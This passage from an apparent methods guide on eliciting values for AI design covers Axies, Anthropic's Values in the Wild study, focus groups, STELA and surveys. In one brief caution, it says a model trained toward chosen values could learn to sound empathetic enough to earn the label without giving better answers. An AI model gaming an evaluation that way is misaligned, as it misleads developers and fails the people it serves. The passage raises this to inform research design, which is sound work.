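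Nobody can read 60,000 opinions in an afternoon, so software is used to select which ones to show. It converts each opinion into a sentence embedding, which is like a word embedding for a whole sentence and consists of 768 numbers. It also computes an embedding for each value an annotator has recorded, by adding the embeddings of the value's name and keywords and scaling the sum to a standard length.

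The software then follows a rule known as farthest-first traversal. For each unread opinion *o*, it finds the distance to the nearest thing already covered:

$$d(o) = \min_{s \in S}\big(1 - \cos(M(o), M(s))\big)$$

*M* is the embedding, and *S* contains every opinion anyone in the group has seen and every value this annotator has recorded. The distance is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The annotator next sees the opinion with the largest *d*(*o*).

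Suppose an annotator working on the medicine reminder has read "I'm scared Dad will take too many" and has recorded privacy as a value from an earlier session. Three opinions are left, with these invented distances:

| Unread opinion | Distance from the opinion already read | Distance from "privacy" | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My son doesn't need to know everything" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
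| "Mum might double her dose" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| "The beeping makes me feel like a patient" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The software shows the annotator the complaint about beeping, which might lead them to add dignity as a value. The software then recalculates the distances, so other complaints about feeling like a patient move down the queue. An opinion shown to one annotator counts as covered for the whole group, so three people working together see more of the corpus than they would separately.

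This rule favours unusual opinions, so it is good at finding values that few people mention, but annotators cannot tell from the opinions they see how common a value is. The rule also selects garbled and off-topic comments, because they too are far from everything else, so annotators will waste some time on those.

After reading each opinion, the annotator can add a value, with a name and keywords, or revise an earlier one. The software suggests five keywords close in meaning to the name. Annotators can also ask for opinions close to a value they have trouble defining. They stop when several new opinions in a row haven't changed their list, and a chart of their progress helps them decide when to do so.

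### Merging the lists

Three annotators with 11 values each have 33 values in total, or 528 possible pairs. The software shows the group the most similar pair first, because merging near-duplicates early removes many later comparisons. The person who wrote each value explains it and can retrieve the opinions that prompted it. The group then merges the two values, rewords them to make the difference clearer, or leaves them unchanged.

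Finally, the annotators check the list against Schwartz's account of what a value is, except for his requirement that values hold across situations. They also write a defining goal for each value, describing what a person who holds it wants in this setting. One Covid-19 list, for example, defines economic prosperity as "being able to pay and afford what you need". An Axies list therefore gives each value a name, definition and context, but not a weight.

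### Two groups, two corpora

In the first experiment, six annotators, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers who studied values, worked in two groups of three. Each group made one list from 59,461 opinions about lifting Covid-19 restrictions and another from 3,221 opinions about energy policy in the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Individual reading took a little over an hour on average, and merging took between 105 and 120 minutes, so each finished list took about nine person-hours.

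| Corpus | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | Autonomy, being social, care, control, economic prosperity, enjoyment, fairness, feasibility, nuclear family, safety, well-being | Acceptance of misbehaviour, autonomy, belonging to a group, conformity, economic security, equality, mental health, pleasure, safety and health |
| Energy | Community, distributional justice, distrust, effectiveness, energy independence, equal opportunities, guidance, innovation, landscape preservation, planning for rainy days, regional benefits, representation, support, sustainability | Community, fairness, free market economy, freedom, inevitability, initiative, involvement, local benefit, nature and landscape, organisational leadership, support, technical reliability, technological innovation |

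Only three names appear in both groups' lists for the same corpus: autonomy for Covid-19, and community and support for energy. Some of the differences are just wording, as with "landscape preservation" and "nature and landscape". But a municipality's survey would have no item called freedom or free market economy if it used the first group's energy list, and none called energy independence if it used the second group's. Some entries are also doubtful as values. Feasibility and inevitability are reasons for or against a policy, and it is hard to see how a person could consider inevitability important.

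To measure how far the lists overlap, the researchers drew 100 opinions at random from each corpus and had crowd workers label them with one list or the other. Three workers labelled each opinion with each list, and a value counted if at least two of them chose it. If *A* is the set of opinions labelled with a value from one list and *B* the set labelled with a value from the other, the overlap is their Jaccard similarity:

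$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose 20 opinions have one group's "economic prosperity", 25 have the other group's "economic security", and 15 of these have both. Then 30 opinions have at least one, and the overlap is 15/30, or 0.5.

Every value overlapped to some extent with at least one value in the other group's list, and Liscio and colleagues conclude that the method is consistent. This is a very weak test, because values marked at random would usually overlap too. If workers marked each of two unrelated values on 20 of the 100 opinions at random, the two would share about four opinions and have an overlap score of about 0.11. The named lists above are better evidence, and they suggest that two groups will find much the same concerns but divide them up differently.

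### Against Schwartz's list

In the second experiment, two graduate students with training in policy rated how much knowing citizens' preferences about each value would help a policymaker. They scored the Covid-19 values much higher for decisions about Covid-19 and the energy values much higher for decisions about energy. This is unsurprising, since the list included names like "energy independence" that mention the topic directly.

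The team later extended the study to include Schwartz's ten values, which made it a better test. The two raters again found the Axies values much more useful in their own setting. The result still depends on two people, who discussed their disagreements before giving their final scores.

In the third experiment, crowd workers (52 at first and 72 after the extension) rated the clarity of the values from 1 to 5. The Covid-19 values averaged 4.41 and the energy values 4.11. Only "distrust" scored below 3, probably because the name doesn't suggest its defining goal, that governments and large companies shouldn't solve problems on citizens' behalf. The two lists, written in an afternoon, did fairly well against Schwartz's values, which he has refined for decades. His were clearer than the energy values and about as clear as the Covid-19 ones.

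When the workers labelled opinions, they found Axies values more often than Schwartz's and agreed more about where they appeared, though agreement was low for every list. For a team choosing a list, this result matters more than the clarity ratings, because people can understand a word and still not know when to apply it. Schwartz's stimulation and tradition had hardly any counterpart in the energy lists, while self-direction and universalism each corresponded to several energy values. A team using his list would have some labels it didn't need and others that were too broad.

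The experiments had no third group that read randomly chosen opinions, so it isn't clear how much the farthest-first rule contributes. The annotators were all highly educated, aged 20 to 35 and living in the Netherlands, and they read machine translations because some weren't fluent in Dutch. A group that included a retired nurse, for example, might well have produced a different Covid-19 list.

### Extraction by a language model

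Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied which values the company's chatbot Claude expresses in real use. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, most of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Language models did most of the work of reading the conversations and naming the values in them.

A smaller model first sorted the conversations by how much judgment they required. It discarded questions like "What's the capital of France?" and kept ones like "Should I become a vegetarian?", which left 308,210 conversations, or 44%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then described each value in Claude's answers in one to four words. Its instructions were to look for places where an answer supported the user's aims, raised new considerations or steered the request in another direction.

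The published examples come from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and they show how broadly the method applies the word "value". In one, a user wants shorter titles for products such as artificial mousse cups, and the model's list is helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence, which just describe good service. In another, a user wants proof that currency trading is forbidden in Islam, and the list is epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise, a stance that people could argue about.

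To protect privacy, no employee read the conversations, and the system removed any value that appeared in only one or a few of them. It identified 3,307 different values in Claude's answers. Rare values, which Axies is meant to find, are the most likely to be missing.

### Clustering and naming

The team next organised the 3,307 values into a hierarchy. Software computed an embedding for each value and grouped similar ones with *k*-means, a method that divides items into a chosen number of clusters so that each item is close to the centre of its own. A language model proposed broader values to cover the groups and removed duplicates. It then assigned each narrow value to a broader one and renamed the broader ones to fit their final contents. The system repeated this at each level. The researchers chose the number of levels, *L*, and the number of clusters at the top, *T*. If there are *B*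 values at the base, the target size of each level is the size of the one below it multiplied by

$$r = \sqrt[L-1]{T/B}$$

With four levels, from 3,307 values at the base to five clusters at the top, each level should be about 11.5% as large as the one below it, which gives roughly 380, 44 and 5 clusters. The finished taxonomy has 266, 26 and 5 clusters, presumably because the model removed duplicates. The researchers then reviewed every cluster and rewrote names and descriptions that they found unclear, wordy or inaccurate.

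Practical values account for 31.4% of all mentions, epistemic values (those concerning knowledge and reasoning) for 22.2%, social values for 21.4%, protective values for 13.9% and personal values for 11.1%. The researchers had asked for five categories, so this division is not evidence that AI values come in five kinds. The lower levels are more useful to a designer because, like a context-specific list, they make distinctions such as that between patient autonomy in health care and learner autonomy in education.

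### What the 98.8% check covers

Six reviewers compared the model's output with 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They accepted the AI values in 79 of them (98.8%), but with so few conversations, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 93%. More importantly, the reviewers saw the model's answer and judged whether it covered the values they would have chosen, and people are more likely to accept a reasonable list than to produce the same one themselves. Huang and colleagues didn't measure how often the reviewers agreed with one another, which they list as a limitation.

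Scott Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024) used a stricter check in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations*. They trained models to extract full statements, such as "Mothers should feed colostrum to their newborns", instead of one-word values. Two judges then rated statements extracted by people and by models without knowing which were which. The trained models did about as well as one of the two human annotators. The second annotator did better than the first and all the models at extracting statements about what people should do, the kind closest to values. This test was also small, with 32 paragraphs, but it compared the models with people who had worked from the text alone.

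The wording of the prompt can also change the results a lot. When Huang and colleagues counted only values that users stated outright, they found human values in 45.1% of conversations. In another prompt, they asked how Claude had responded to the user's values and told the model to consider values that the user expresses "or strongly implies". With this prompt, they found human values in 64.3% of conversations.

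### A record of what the model already does

To protect privacy, the researchers counted users' values only when users stated them explicitly, so the 54.9% figure doesn't show that more than half of the users had no values at stake. For Claude, they also counted values implied by its answers. They found AI values in all but 1.4% of conversations, with an average of four per conversation.

Even the human values it did find are mostly about the task. The most common was authenticity, which appeared in 3.8% of conversations, most often when people wanted help with marketing, fiction or career documents. We learn little about how someone wants to live from their request for an authentic-sounding cover letter.

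The AI values, by contrast, are largely the product of training. Anthropic trained Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the most common values in its answers were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Huang and colleagues reasonably treat this match as evidence that the training is working as intended. Users also have some influence, since Claude often repeats the values they express. For instance, when a user expressed patient autonomy, Claude's answer also expressed it 60.7% of the time. But Claude repeated a user's value in only 1.2% of the conversations where it strongly resisted the user, so users' values appear in its answers mainly when it already supports them.

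Claude also did the labelling, and a model trained to be helpful may apply the label "helpfulness" too readily. A label can also describe the content of an answer rather than the model's own stance. If a model writes a prayer at a user's request, the label may be "religious devotion", and the reviewers couldn't decide whether that was right.

### If a developer uses the result as a target

If a developer trained the next model to express the values on this list in the same proportions, the new model would reproduce the old one's patterns of behavior, including its omissions. The developer would have no new evidence that anyone wanted those patterns.

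The proportions would be especially misleading as a measure of priority. Claude strongly resisted users in 3.0% of conversations, often when they wanted harmful content, and values such as harm prevention were prominent then. Those values are rare because most people don't ask for harmful things, so their rarity doesn't mean they should have low priority.

The list also includes "dominance", "amorality" and "sexual exploitation", all at very low frequencies. Huang and colleagues treated these as possible signs that users had bypassed Claude's safeguards, and reported them to the company's safety teams. This was clearly right, but the researchers needed a standard from outside the data to make that judgment, because frequencies don't show that amorality is a fault and historical accuracy isn't.

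Other researchers have reused the taxonomy. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) uses all 266 first-level clusters as its set of values. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) narrows the taxonomy to label moral arguments, and cautions that the taxonomy reflects assistant-style chats with a single family of models. Both uses are reasonable, since studying many different values requires a long list.

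*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) trains chosen values into models and then measures the values they express, using a prompt almost identical to that of Huang and colleagues. A developer who did this for a product would also need to test whether the model's answers had improved, because a model can learn to sound empathetic enough to earn the label without giving better answers to a worried carer.

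### Successors in 2026

For Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, researchers grouped the 3,307 mined values by hand into a fixed list of 339. Claude then marked each value as present or absent in each of 309,815 conversations, drawn equally from three models and 20 languages. The researchers looked for values that tend to occur together and found four main contrasts, such as warmth against rigour. Claude's answers leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour in English and Russian.

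The four contrasts capture only 15% of the variation between conversations after adjusting for the task, the topic and the user's values. Anthropic points out that the results match people's impressions of the models, including those of its own staff. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* objects that this is not an independent check, and that a model from the same family assigned the labels. Anthropic says it does not know how much of the difference between languages is desirable, which it could learn only by asking the people who speak them.

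The same method can also start from human writing. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, more than half of them from a forum for women. GPT-4o named the main value behind each of the two options in a dilemma, such as fulfilment for moving to a city and stability for staying in a small town. This produced 2,288 values, which the researchers clustered into 175, then 33, then four. Two researchers checked 800 of GPT-4o's choices, and both accepted 92%.

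The top four are exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection. These closely resemble Schwartz's four broad groups: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence. The resemblance can't be counted as independent support for his theory, because GPT-4o was almost certainly trained on text about Schwartz, and the researchers chose the number four and edited the names.

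Chen and colleagues also had three models choose between the options. All three consistently favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. A developer who took a model's choices as the target would build that preference into the next model.

A more direct way to check values mined from text is to show them to the people whose words they came from. *AI and My Values* (2026) reports a study in which people who had chatted with an AI companion for a month gave their views on the values a model had drawn from those chats. Few forum users would take part in such a study, but the residents in a trial of the medicine reminder might.

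### Choosing between people and models

| | Axies | *Values in the Wild* |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About nine hours of people's time per list | Little human reading, but several model calls per conversation |
| Coverage | Favours unusual opinions; gives no frequencies | Covers the whole corpus; removes the rarest values |
| Repeatability | Groups find similar concerns but different lists | Others can rerun the prompts, but not on Anthropic's data |
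| Who names the values | Annotators, who discuss each one | A model, with edits by researchers |

Nine hours is little time to spend on a few thousand opinions about one product, and the annotators also learn what worries residents. Model extraction makes more sense when the corpus is too large to sample well or when the team wants to compare many settings. Of the two methods, only model extraction gives frequencies, though these need the same corrections as any other classifier's counts.

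Neither method is fully repeatable. Two groups using Axies will disagree about the names and boundaries of values. A model may give more stable answers, but it can repeat the same mistake 300,000 times, and privacy rules may prevent anyone from noticing. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups use its staff's tool to investigate their own questions about Claude's conversations. The groups could see only the final categories and percentages, so they tested their questions on WildChat first. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations. A team mining a public forum can avoid this problem by reading a sample of posts from every cluster.

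Whoever groups and names the values has a lot of influence in both methods. Anthropic's researchers reduced the same 3,307 values to 266 clusters with a model's help and to 339 by hand. The names matter even more than the number of clusters, because most readers never look inside them. A cluster of remarks such as "I can manage", "stop checking on me" and "I don't want a fuss" could be named "independence", "privacy" or "refusal of help". A designer who reads "independence" will probably give the resident more control, while one who reads "refusal of help" may have the robot alert the daughter.

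A team can test its cluster names by showing the contents of each cluster, without the name, to two people who didn't help group them, and asking each person to name it. One of the two should be someone the label describes, such as a resident who takes the tablets. If they choose different names, the team should reread the original posts before writing a definition.

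## Running focus groups and stakeholder workshops

A focus group is a guided discussion among a handful of people, usually lasting an hour or two. The moderator can ask participants what they mean by a vague phrase such as "a fuss", which researchers can't ask someone who wrote an old forum post. A stakeholder workshop adds a task, such as ranking cards or deciding what a system should do in a given case.

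Focus groups and stakeholder workshops follow much the same procedure. A team lists the people a system will affect, recruits some of them, and chooses something concrete for them to discuss with a moderator. The team records and transcribes the discussion, codes the transcript by marking each passage with the concern or value it expresses, and takes the results back to the participants.

### Deciding whom to invite

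Value sensitive design distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. For the medicine reminder, the resident and the care worker who receives the alerts are direct stakeholders, while a roommate who hears the beeping is an indirect one. A practical way to find stakeholders is to follow each message the system sends and ask who receives it, whom it is about and who else it affects.

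Teams can miss a harm even when they think carefully about the main user. One team developing a fall detector for nursing homes replaced camera images with a virtual model of the room to protect residents' privacy. The team overlooked the moral burden on relatives and carers, who could then check on residents at any hour.

If the manager of a care home picks the participants, the team will probably meet residents who get on well with the manager. The team should also look for people who have refused or stopped using a similar device, and visit people who can't come to a meeting. Residents may not want to criticise staff who are sitting beside them, so it makes sense to start with separate groups for residents, relatives and staff.

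Some topics are better discussed in a private interview than in a group. Interviews, some of which AI systems now conduct, may also be cheaper. NNLM (2016), a US network of medical libraries, summarises a comparison that found individual interviews consistently more cost-effective than focus groups. A group is worth the extra money when people need to respond to one another, for example when a daughter hears for the first time why other people's parents dislike being checked on.

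### Asking about situations

When a moderator asks people what their values are, they tend to give short answers like "family" or "respect". Most people rarely name their values in everyday life, and their priorities can change with the situation. Researchers use the term "situated values" for the values that guide a person's judgment in a specific situation. These are similar to the context-specific values that Axies produces, but they start from the person's own experience.

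Researchers working on software for job negotiations compared three ways to identify the values of six working people. Over a week, each participant took and tagged at least ten photographs of things that mattered to them at work and at home. They also filled in Schwartz's portrait questionnaire, and then explained their photographs in an interview. A senior manager had photographed a traffic jam because being alone in the car with music was a rare chance to relax, a detail no researcher would have put on a questionnaire.

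Most of the values came up with all three methods. However, universalism, which the questionnaire identified as important to four people, hardly featured in what they photographed or talked about. Four of the six found the questionnaire difficult. All six talked easily about their pictures, though some couldn't name the value behind them, and few mentioned giving up one value for another. Six people are too few to show which method is best, but the study suggests that a team should ask directly about conflicts between values and offer more than one way to answer.

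A moderator can get from a story to a value by repeatedly asking why, a technique called laddering. For example, a participant might say they want to work from home. When the moderator asks why, they say it lets them decide where to work each day. When the moderator asks why that matters, they say they want to run their own life. The value is autonomy, though the participant may never use the word.

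Scenarios, prototypes and value cards can also prompt discussion. A scenario is a short story about the system in use. It lets people discuss a product that doesn't exist yet, but its writer has already chosen the conflict. A prototype makes consequences easier to imagine, though people may discuss design details, such as button size, and never ask whether they want the product at all. Value cards, like those in Zhong and Schmiedel's care-home study, give people words they may lack, but also make the values on the cards more likely to come up. It is therefore better to introduce the cards after people have told their own stories.

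### Moderating the discussion

The first or most confident person to speak can influence what everyone else says. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched another in length. When the others in the room, who were working with Asch, all gave the same wrong answer, participants went along with it about a third of the time, but much less often when they could write their answers privately. Asch's participants could see the right answer, whereas people discussing whether a robot should alert a relative have nothing to measure, so agreement in the room is weak evidence that they all hold the same view.

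Groups also tend to overlook what only one member knows. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus showed that groups often failed to choose the best candidate when each member held different pieces of the evidence in that candidate's favour. This is a serious problem for a team looking for harms that others have missed, because only one participant, such as a roommate or a night nurse, may know about them.

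The simplest safeguard is to have people write down their answers before anyone speaks. The moderator can then ask each person in turn, starting with someone different each time, what they have seen that the others may not have. A second private answer after the discussion shows who has changed their mind, though not whether they were persuaded or just gave in.

Moderators influence the results too, through the questions they ask and the remarks they follow up on. The transcript should include the moderator's words, so whoever codes it can tell whether a participant brought up a value such as privacy or only agreed that it mattered.

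### From autonomy to advice for lung patients

The Dutch research organisation TNO has developed a method for turning stories like these into rules for an app. In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values* (2025), Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues tested it on Aerial, an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which makes breathing difficult. Aerial combines a 12-item questionnaire with measurements of blood oxygen, lung function and temperature to estimate the risk of a flare-up. Its advice ranges from breathing techniques to contacting a health professional immediately.

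The team first held a focus group with a general practitioner, a GP's assistant, a pharmacist and two COPD patients. It used their experiences to write three scenarios about responsibility and printed them on large posters. In a two-hour workshop, three people wrote down their own thoughts for five minutes, then discussed what the app should do in each scenario and why. They could refer to a list of common health-care values.

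The participants debated whether the app should send a smoker to the doctor more often than a non-smoker who looks after their health. The facilitator then asked whether the app should take smoking into account at all. One participant replied that people have a right to keep such habits private, while another thought that ignoring them would leave the causes of the illness untreated. Privacy ended up on the list of values, but it might not have without the facilitator's question.

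Ziegfeld and colleagues coded the transcripts and notes and found ten values: trustworthiness, patient autonomy, patient well-being, sustainable healthcare, responsibility, pressure on healthcare, privacy, transparency, fairness and tradition. Participants struggled to name values, so the facilitator often translated their stories into value terms and, where possible, checked the terms with them. The researchers categorised the rest afterwards. "Pressure on healthcare" is a problem rather than a value, and it overlaps with "sustainable healthcare".

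For the next stage, which they call value specification, the researchers chose autonomy, well-being and pressure on healthcare. They used the literature to break each down into "contributors", measurable things that raise or lower it. The table shows the steps from autonomy as a general value to a rule for the app.

| Step | Result for autonomy |
|---|---|
| Meaning in this setting | The patient has a say in choosing among the available treatments |
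| Contributors | Include knowledge of the illness, the possibility of deciding, social support, and adherence to therapy |
| Scale for adherence | Five levels, with 5 meaning that the patient does not follow the treatment |
| Example of a rule | Moderate pain normally calls for medication, but at level 5 the app should advise seeing a doctor |

The example comes from an early pilot, whose participants reasoned that a doctor could explain why the medicine matters and find out what was stopping the patient from taking it. In the main workshop, a pharmacist, a children's nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who also has COPD spent two and a half hours with the cards and a gameboard. Each picked three contributors, and then the group agreed on three. They placed these along an arrow, with larger gaps for larger differences in importance. They then put coloured poker chips on each level of each scale,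 with green for care at home without medication, yellow for medication and red for contacting a professional. Finally, they discussed combinations and exceptional cases, such as a pandemic.

The participants rejected some of the researchers' assumptions. They added shortness of breath on a blank card because it is a more typical symptom of COPD than pain. They didn't want the app to consider staff shortages, though one participant pointed out that shortages are uncommon in COPD care and that the answer might be different for cancer. The paper lists shortness of breath, lifestyle and adherence as the final three contributors, but later states that the group left out lifestyle because it was too similar to adherence.

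The group's rule for combining contributors was that the most cautious advice wins. If 1 stands for care at home, 2 for medication and 3 for contacting a professional, the app's advice is

$$r = \max(r_1, r_2, r_3)$$

where *r*₁ to *r*₃ are the recommendations for the three contributors. This rule is easy to program and to check, but it makes the ranking on the arrow irrelevant, because even the least important contributor can send the patient to the doctor. It also increases the number of visits. If each of three contributors independently called for a professional in 10% of cases, the app would recommend one in 27%. That conflicts with the aim of reducing pressure on healthcare, one of the three values the workshop was meant to balance.

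The treatment of autonomy is more worrying. A patient who understands a treatment and decides against it is exercising autonomy, but would score badly on adherence. If the app measures autonomy by adherence, it could end up enforcing compliance in the name of autonomy. The same could happen with the medicine reminder if its designers took every skipped tablet as a sign that the resident had lost control. A patient without medical training might have noticed this, but the main workshop included none. Its participants came from the researchers' own networks, and the three people in the first workshop worked at their institute. Ziegfeld and colleagues present the values as illustrations of the method and call for tests with more representative participants. The method is promising, mainly because its results are specific enough to disagree with.

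### Ethical theories as prompts

Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, tested whether moral philosophy helps people find more values. They had 71 information systems students plan one of three products: an app for bike couriers, a smart teddy bear or a telemedicine service. The students first made a product roadmap, a plan of features based on technology, competitors and what customers presumably want. After about six hours of teaching on ethics, they reconsidered the same product from three perspectives. For utilitarianism, they listed benefits and harms to everyone affected. For virtue ethics, they considered how the product might change people's character. For deontology, or duty ethics, they asked which of their personal principles the product would undermine or should support.

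| Average per student or team | Roadmap | New ideas from the ethics task |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that express a value | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Possible harms | 0 | 10.0 |
| Stakeholder groups mentioned | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Kinds of value covered, such as technical or social | 2.1 | 4.3 |

The utilitarian questions produced 9.3 of the new value ideas, virtue ethics 5.9 and duty ethics 2.5. The ideas also became less predictable. On average, 70% of participants shared any given idea from the roadmap, compared with 40% for the ethics task. Virtue and duty ethics led to the most unusual ideas, including tactfulness and gratefulness. The students still almost entirely ignored the environment, which accounted for 1.1% of value ideas in the ethics task and none in the roadmap.

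These are large differences, but the comparison favours the ethics task. A roadmap is a plan of what to build, so unsurprisingly nobody listed harms in it. The utilitarian question explicitly asks for them. Every student also did the ethics task second, when they already knew the product, and answered three sets of questions instead of one. Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge the fixed order, and they counted each idea only the first time a student mentioned it, which removes repetition but not the benefit of practice. This counting rule also puts duty ethics at a disadvantage, because the duty ethics questions always came last.

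A better test would randomly assign some students to spend the same amount of time answering a plain question, such as "Who could this hurt, and how?" Without that comparison, the study gives good reason to ask about harm and character but doesn't show how much the philosophy adds.

The students were also guessing what couriers, children and patients care about, so the three sets of questions are most useful to a team preparing its own scenarios. Finding harms doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. In a dissertation on the same line of research, Bednar reports that participants remained optimistic about the products and largely ignored their own critical arguments. It would be wise to give the list of harms to someone with the authority to delay the product.

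### STELA and rules for chatbots

For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind used focus groups to write rules for chatbots. They recruited 44 people from four communities with a history of marginalisation in the United States: 12 women, nine Latinos, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. Each community had two 90-minute online sessions, with four to six people in each, and participants received $150.

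The researchers asked experts on hateful speech to list typical themes for each community. They then had a language model try to provoke a chatbot into bad answers on these themes. For each session, they selected six to ten borderline conversations, leaving out answers that were clearly harmless or very toxic. Participants rated how appropriate each answer was before the session, discussed it with a professional moderator, and rated it again anonymously.

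In one conversation, a chatbot tells a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years of industry experience makes them ineligible for a scholarship. A participant worried that such an answer could discourage someone from going to university at all. In another, a chatbot explains that African Americans are underrepresented in technology because fewer have computers and internet access. A participant called this partly correct, but said it left out that states don't provide the same services to Black schools.

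Two researchers separately turned the comments into draft rules. For example, a complaint that an answer sounded judgmental and mean became a rule against being rude or judgmental. They kept rules that only one of them had found. After merging similar rules, they had 38, which they compared with the rules developers published in 2022 and 2023 for Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2.

| What the rule asks for | STELA (38 rules) | Claude (57) | Sparrow (23) | Llama 2 (11) |
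|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpfulness | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Humility, such as admitting uncertainty | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Factual accuracy | 11% | 2% | 8% | 7% |
| Avoiding harm | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Respect for human rights | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |

The percentages are shares of all the categories assigned, since one rule can belong to several. Participants wanted sources, context and an admission of doubt on complicated questions. They also wanted politeness, but several said truth should never be sacrificed for it. The developers' rules dealt much more with preventing harm, and only Claude's mentioned risks to human existence.

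Some of this contrast comes from the design of the study. Participants discussed conversations from which the researchers had removed the most toxic answers, so they had less reason to ask for rules against such answers. None of the sample conversations in Bergman and colleagues' paper would lead anyone to mention weapons or human extinction. The zero for human rights also comes partly from the coding. The codebook counts freedom from discrimination as a human right, but the researchers put a STELA rule against racial and religious prejudice under impartiality.

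The differences between communities are even less certain. The Southeast Asian sessions led to eight rules about helpfulness and the women's sessions to two, but each community discussed its own set of conversations. The more specific findings are stronger because a developer can act on them without knowing how many people agree. For instance, Latino participants objected to the term "illegal aliens", and African American participants didn't want a chatbot to infer race from skin colour.

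Participants had limited influence over the result. They could say which themes were missing in each community's first session, and the researchers used their answers to prepare the second. But they didn't write the rules or talk to the chatbot themselves. They also didn't have to reach agreement, so the study leaves conflicts between rules unresolved. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge these limits and leave open how developers should use the rules. A later project, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), gives communities a role in testing as well. In its method for evaluating health-care chatbots, community members and experts create the categories and judgments together.

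### How many groups are enough

The usual advice is to stop when new groups no longer raise new themes, a point known as saturation. In *What about N?*, Carlsen and Glenton (2011) examined 220 focus group papers and found that 183 gave no reason for the number of groups and only 28 cited saturation.

The best-known evidence on how many focus groups to run comes from *How Many Focus Groups Are Enough?* (Guest, Namey and McKenna, 2017), which analysed 40 groups of African American men in Durham, North Carolina, on how they look after their health and seek care. Two or three groups are likely to capture about 80% of the themes, and three to six about 90%, according to *Riddle me this*, an article by FHI 360, a research organisation involved in the study. *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis* (Wutich, Beresford and Bernard, 2024) reviewed the wider literature and arrived at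 four groups, or nine interviews.

These numbers apply to fairly similar people answering similar questions. A team that wants to hear from residents, relatives and staff should therefore plan three or four groups of each. *Perceptions on the use of pricing strategies to stimulate healthy eating*, a Dutch study, stopped after seven groups because hardly any new codes were appearing. Four of the groups were native Dutch, two were Turkish and only one was Moroccan, so the study can't show what a second Moroccan group would have added. STELA held only two sessions per community, so it probably missed some of each community's concerns.

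Rare themes take far more groups. Using simulations, van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation*, found that the sample size needed depends more on how likely each theme is to come up than on how many themes there are. If a theme has a chance *p* of coming up in any one group, and the groups are independent, the chance of hearing it at least once in *n* groups is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

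| Chance of coming up in one group | Chance of hearing it in four groups | Groups needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 5 |
| 25% | 68% | 11 |
| 10% | 34% | 29 |

Few teams can afford 29 groups. If a rare harm could be serious, they would do better to seek out people likely to have experienced it, such as residents who have had a bad reaction to a missed dose. Researchers can also consider information power, the idea that a narrow question, well-chosen participants and a good discussion reduce the number of people needed. *Assisted Suicide and Suicide Prevention*, a study of nurses in long-term care, uses information power alongside saturation.

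Even perfect saturation wouldn't show how common a view is. Suppose six of STELA's 12 women had held the same opinion. Even if the 12 had been a random sample who answered independently, the share among all American women could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 79%. But the researchers had chosen them for the study, and they had heard one another's answers. A focus group can establish what people mean by a value, why they care about it, and that a particular harm can happen. One roommate kept awake by the beeping is enough to put that problem on the list, but finding out how many others are kept awake takes a survey.

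### Taking the findings back to participants

At least two people should code the transcripts independently and check their agreement the same way as for forum posts. They should keep the quotations behind each label and count how many people raised each point, because one talkative participant can mention privacy 15 times. The team can then draft a label and the rule that would follow from it.

Bergman and colleagues had four outside experts check their rules against participants' statements. Experts can judge whether a rule fits the transcript, but a short second meeting is useful because only the participants can say whether it fits what they meant. The team can read out a draft rule, such as "the robot tells the care worker about a missed dose only after a second reminder", and ask when it would be wrong. The team should record any objections it rejects and explain why.

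Participants should also know from the start what they can change. Residents may conclude that the robot shouldn't alert relatives without the residents' consent. If the company has already promised families those alerts, the team should say so before the discussion begins and ask about decisions that are still open, such as how long the robot waits before sending one.

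## Surveying customers and the public

A team needs a survey to find out how many roommates the medicine reminder's beeping wakes, or whether residents in general put privacy above safety. The team has to decide whom to ask, how to word the questions and how much each answer should count. Any of these decisions can change a result by ten or twenty percentage points.

### Whom to ask

The sampling frame is the set of people a team draws its participants from. A company's easiest frame is its customer list, but for the medicine reminder that list mostly names the sons and daughters who paid for it. Care homes have lists of residents, but nobody keeps a list of roommates, so the team would have to draw room numbers at random and ask whoever shares the room.

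Suppose 40 of 200 randomly chosen roommates report that the beeping wakes them. The estimate is 20%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points:

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{200}} \approx \pm 0.055$$

Here *p* is the share who gave the answer and *n* is the number of people asked. The margin covers only the chance variation in who was sampled. It doesn't account for roommates who refused to answer or had already moved out because of the noise.

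### Open and closed questions

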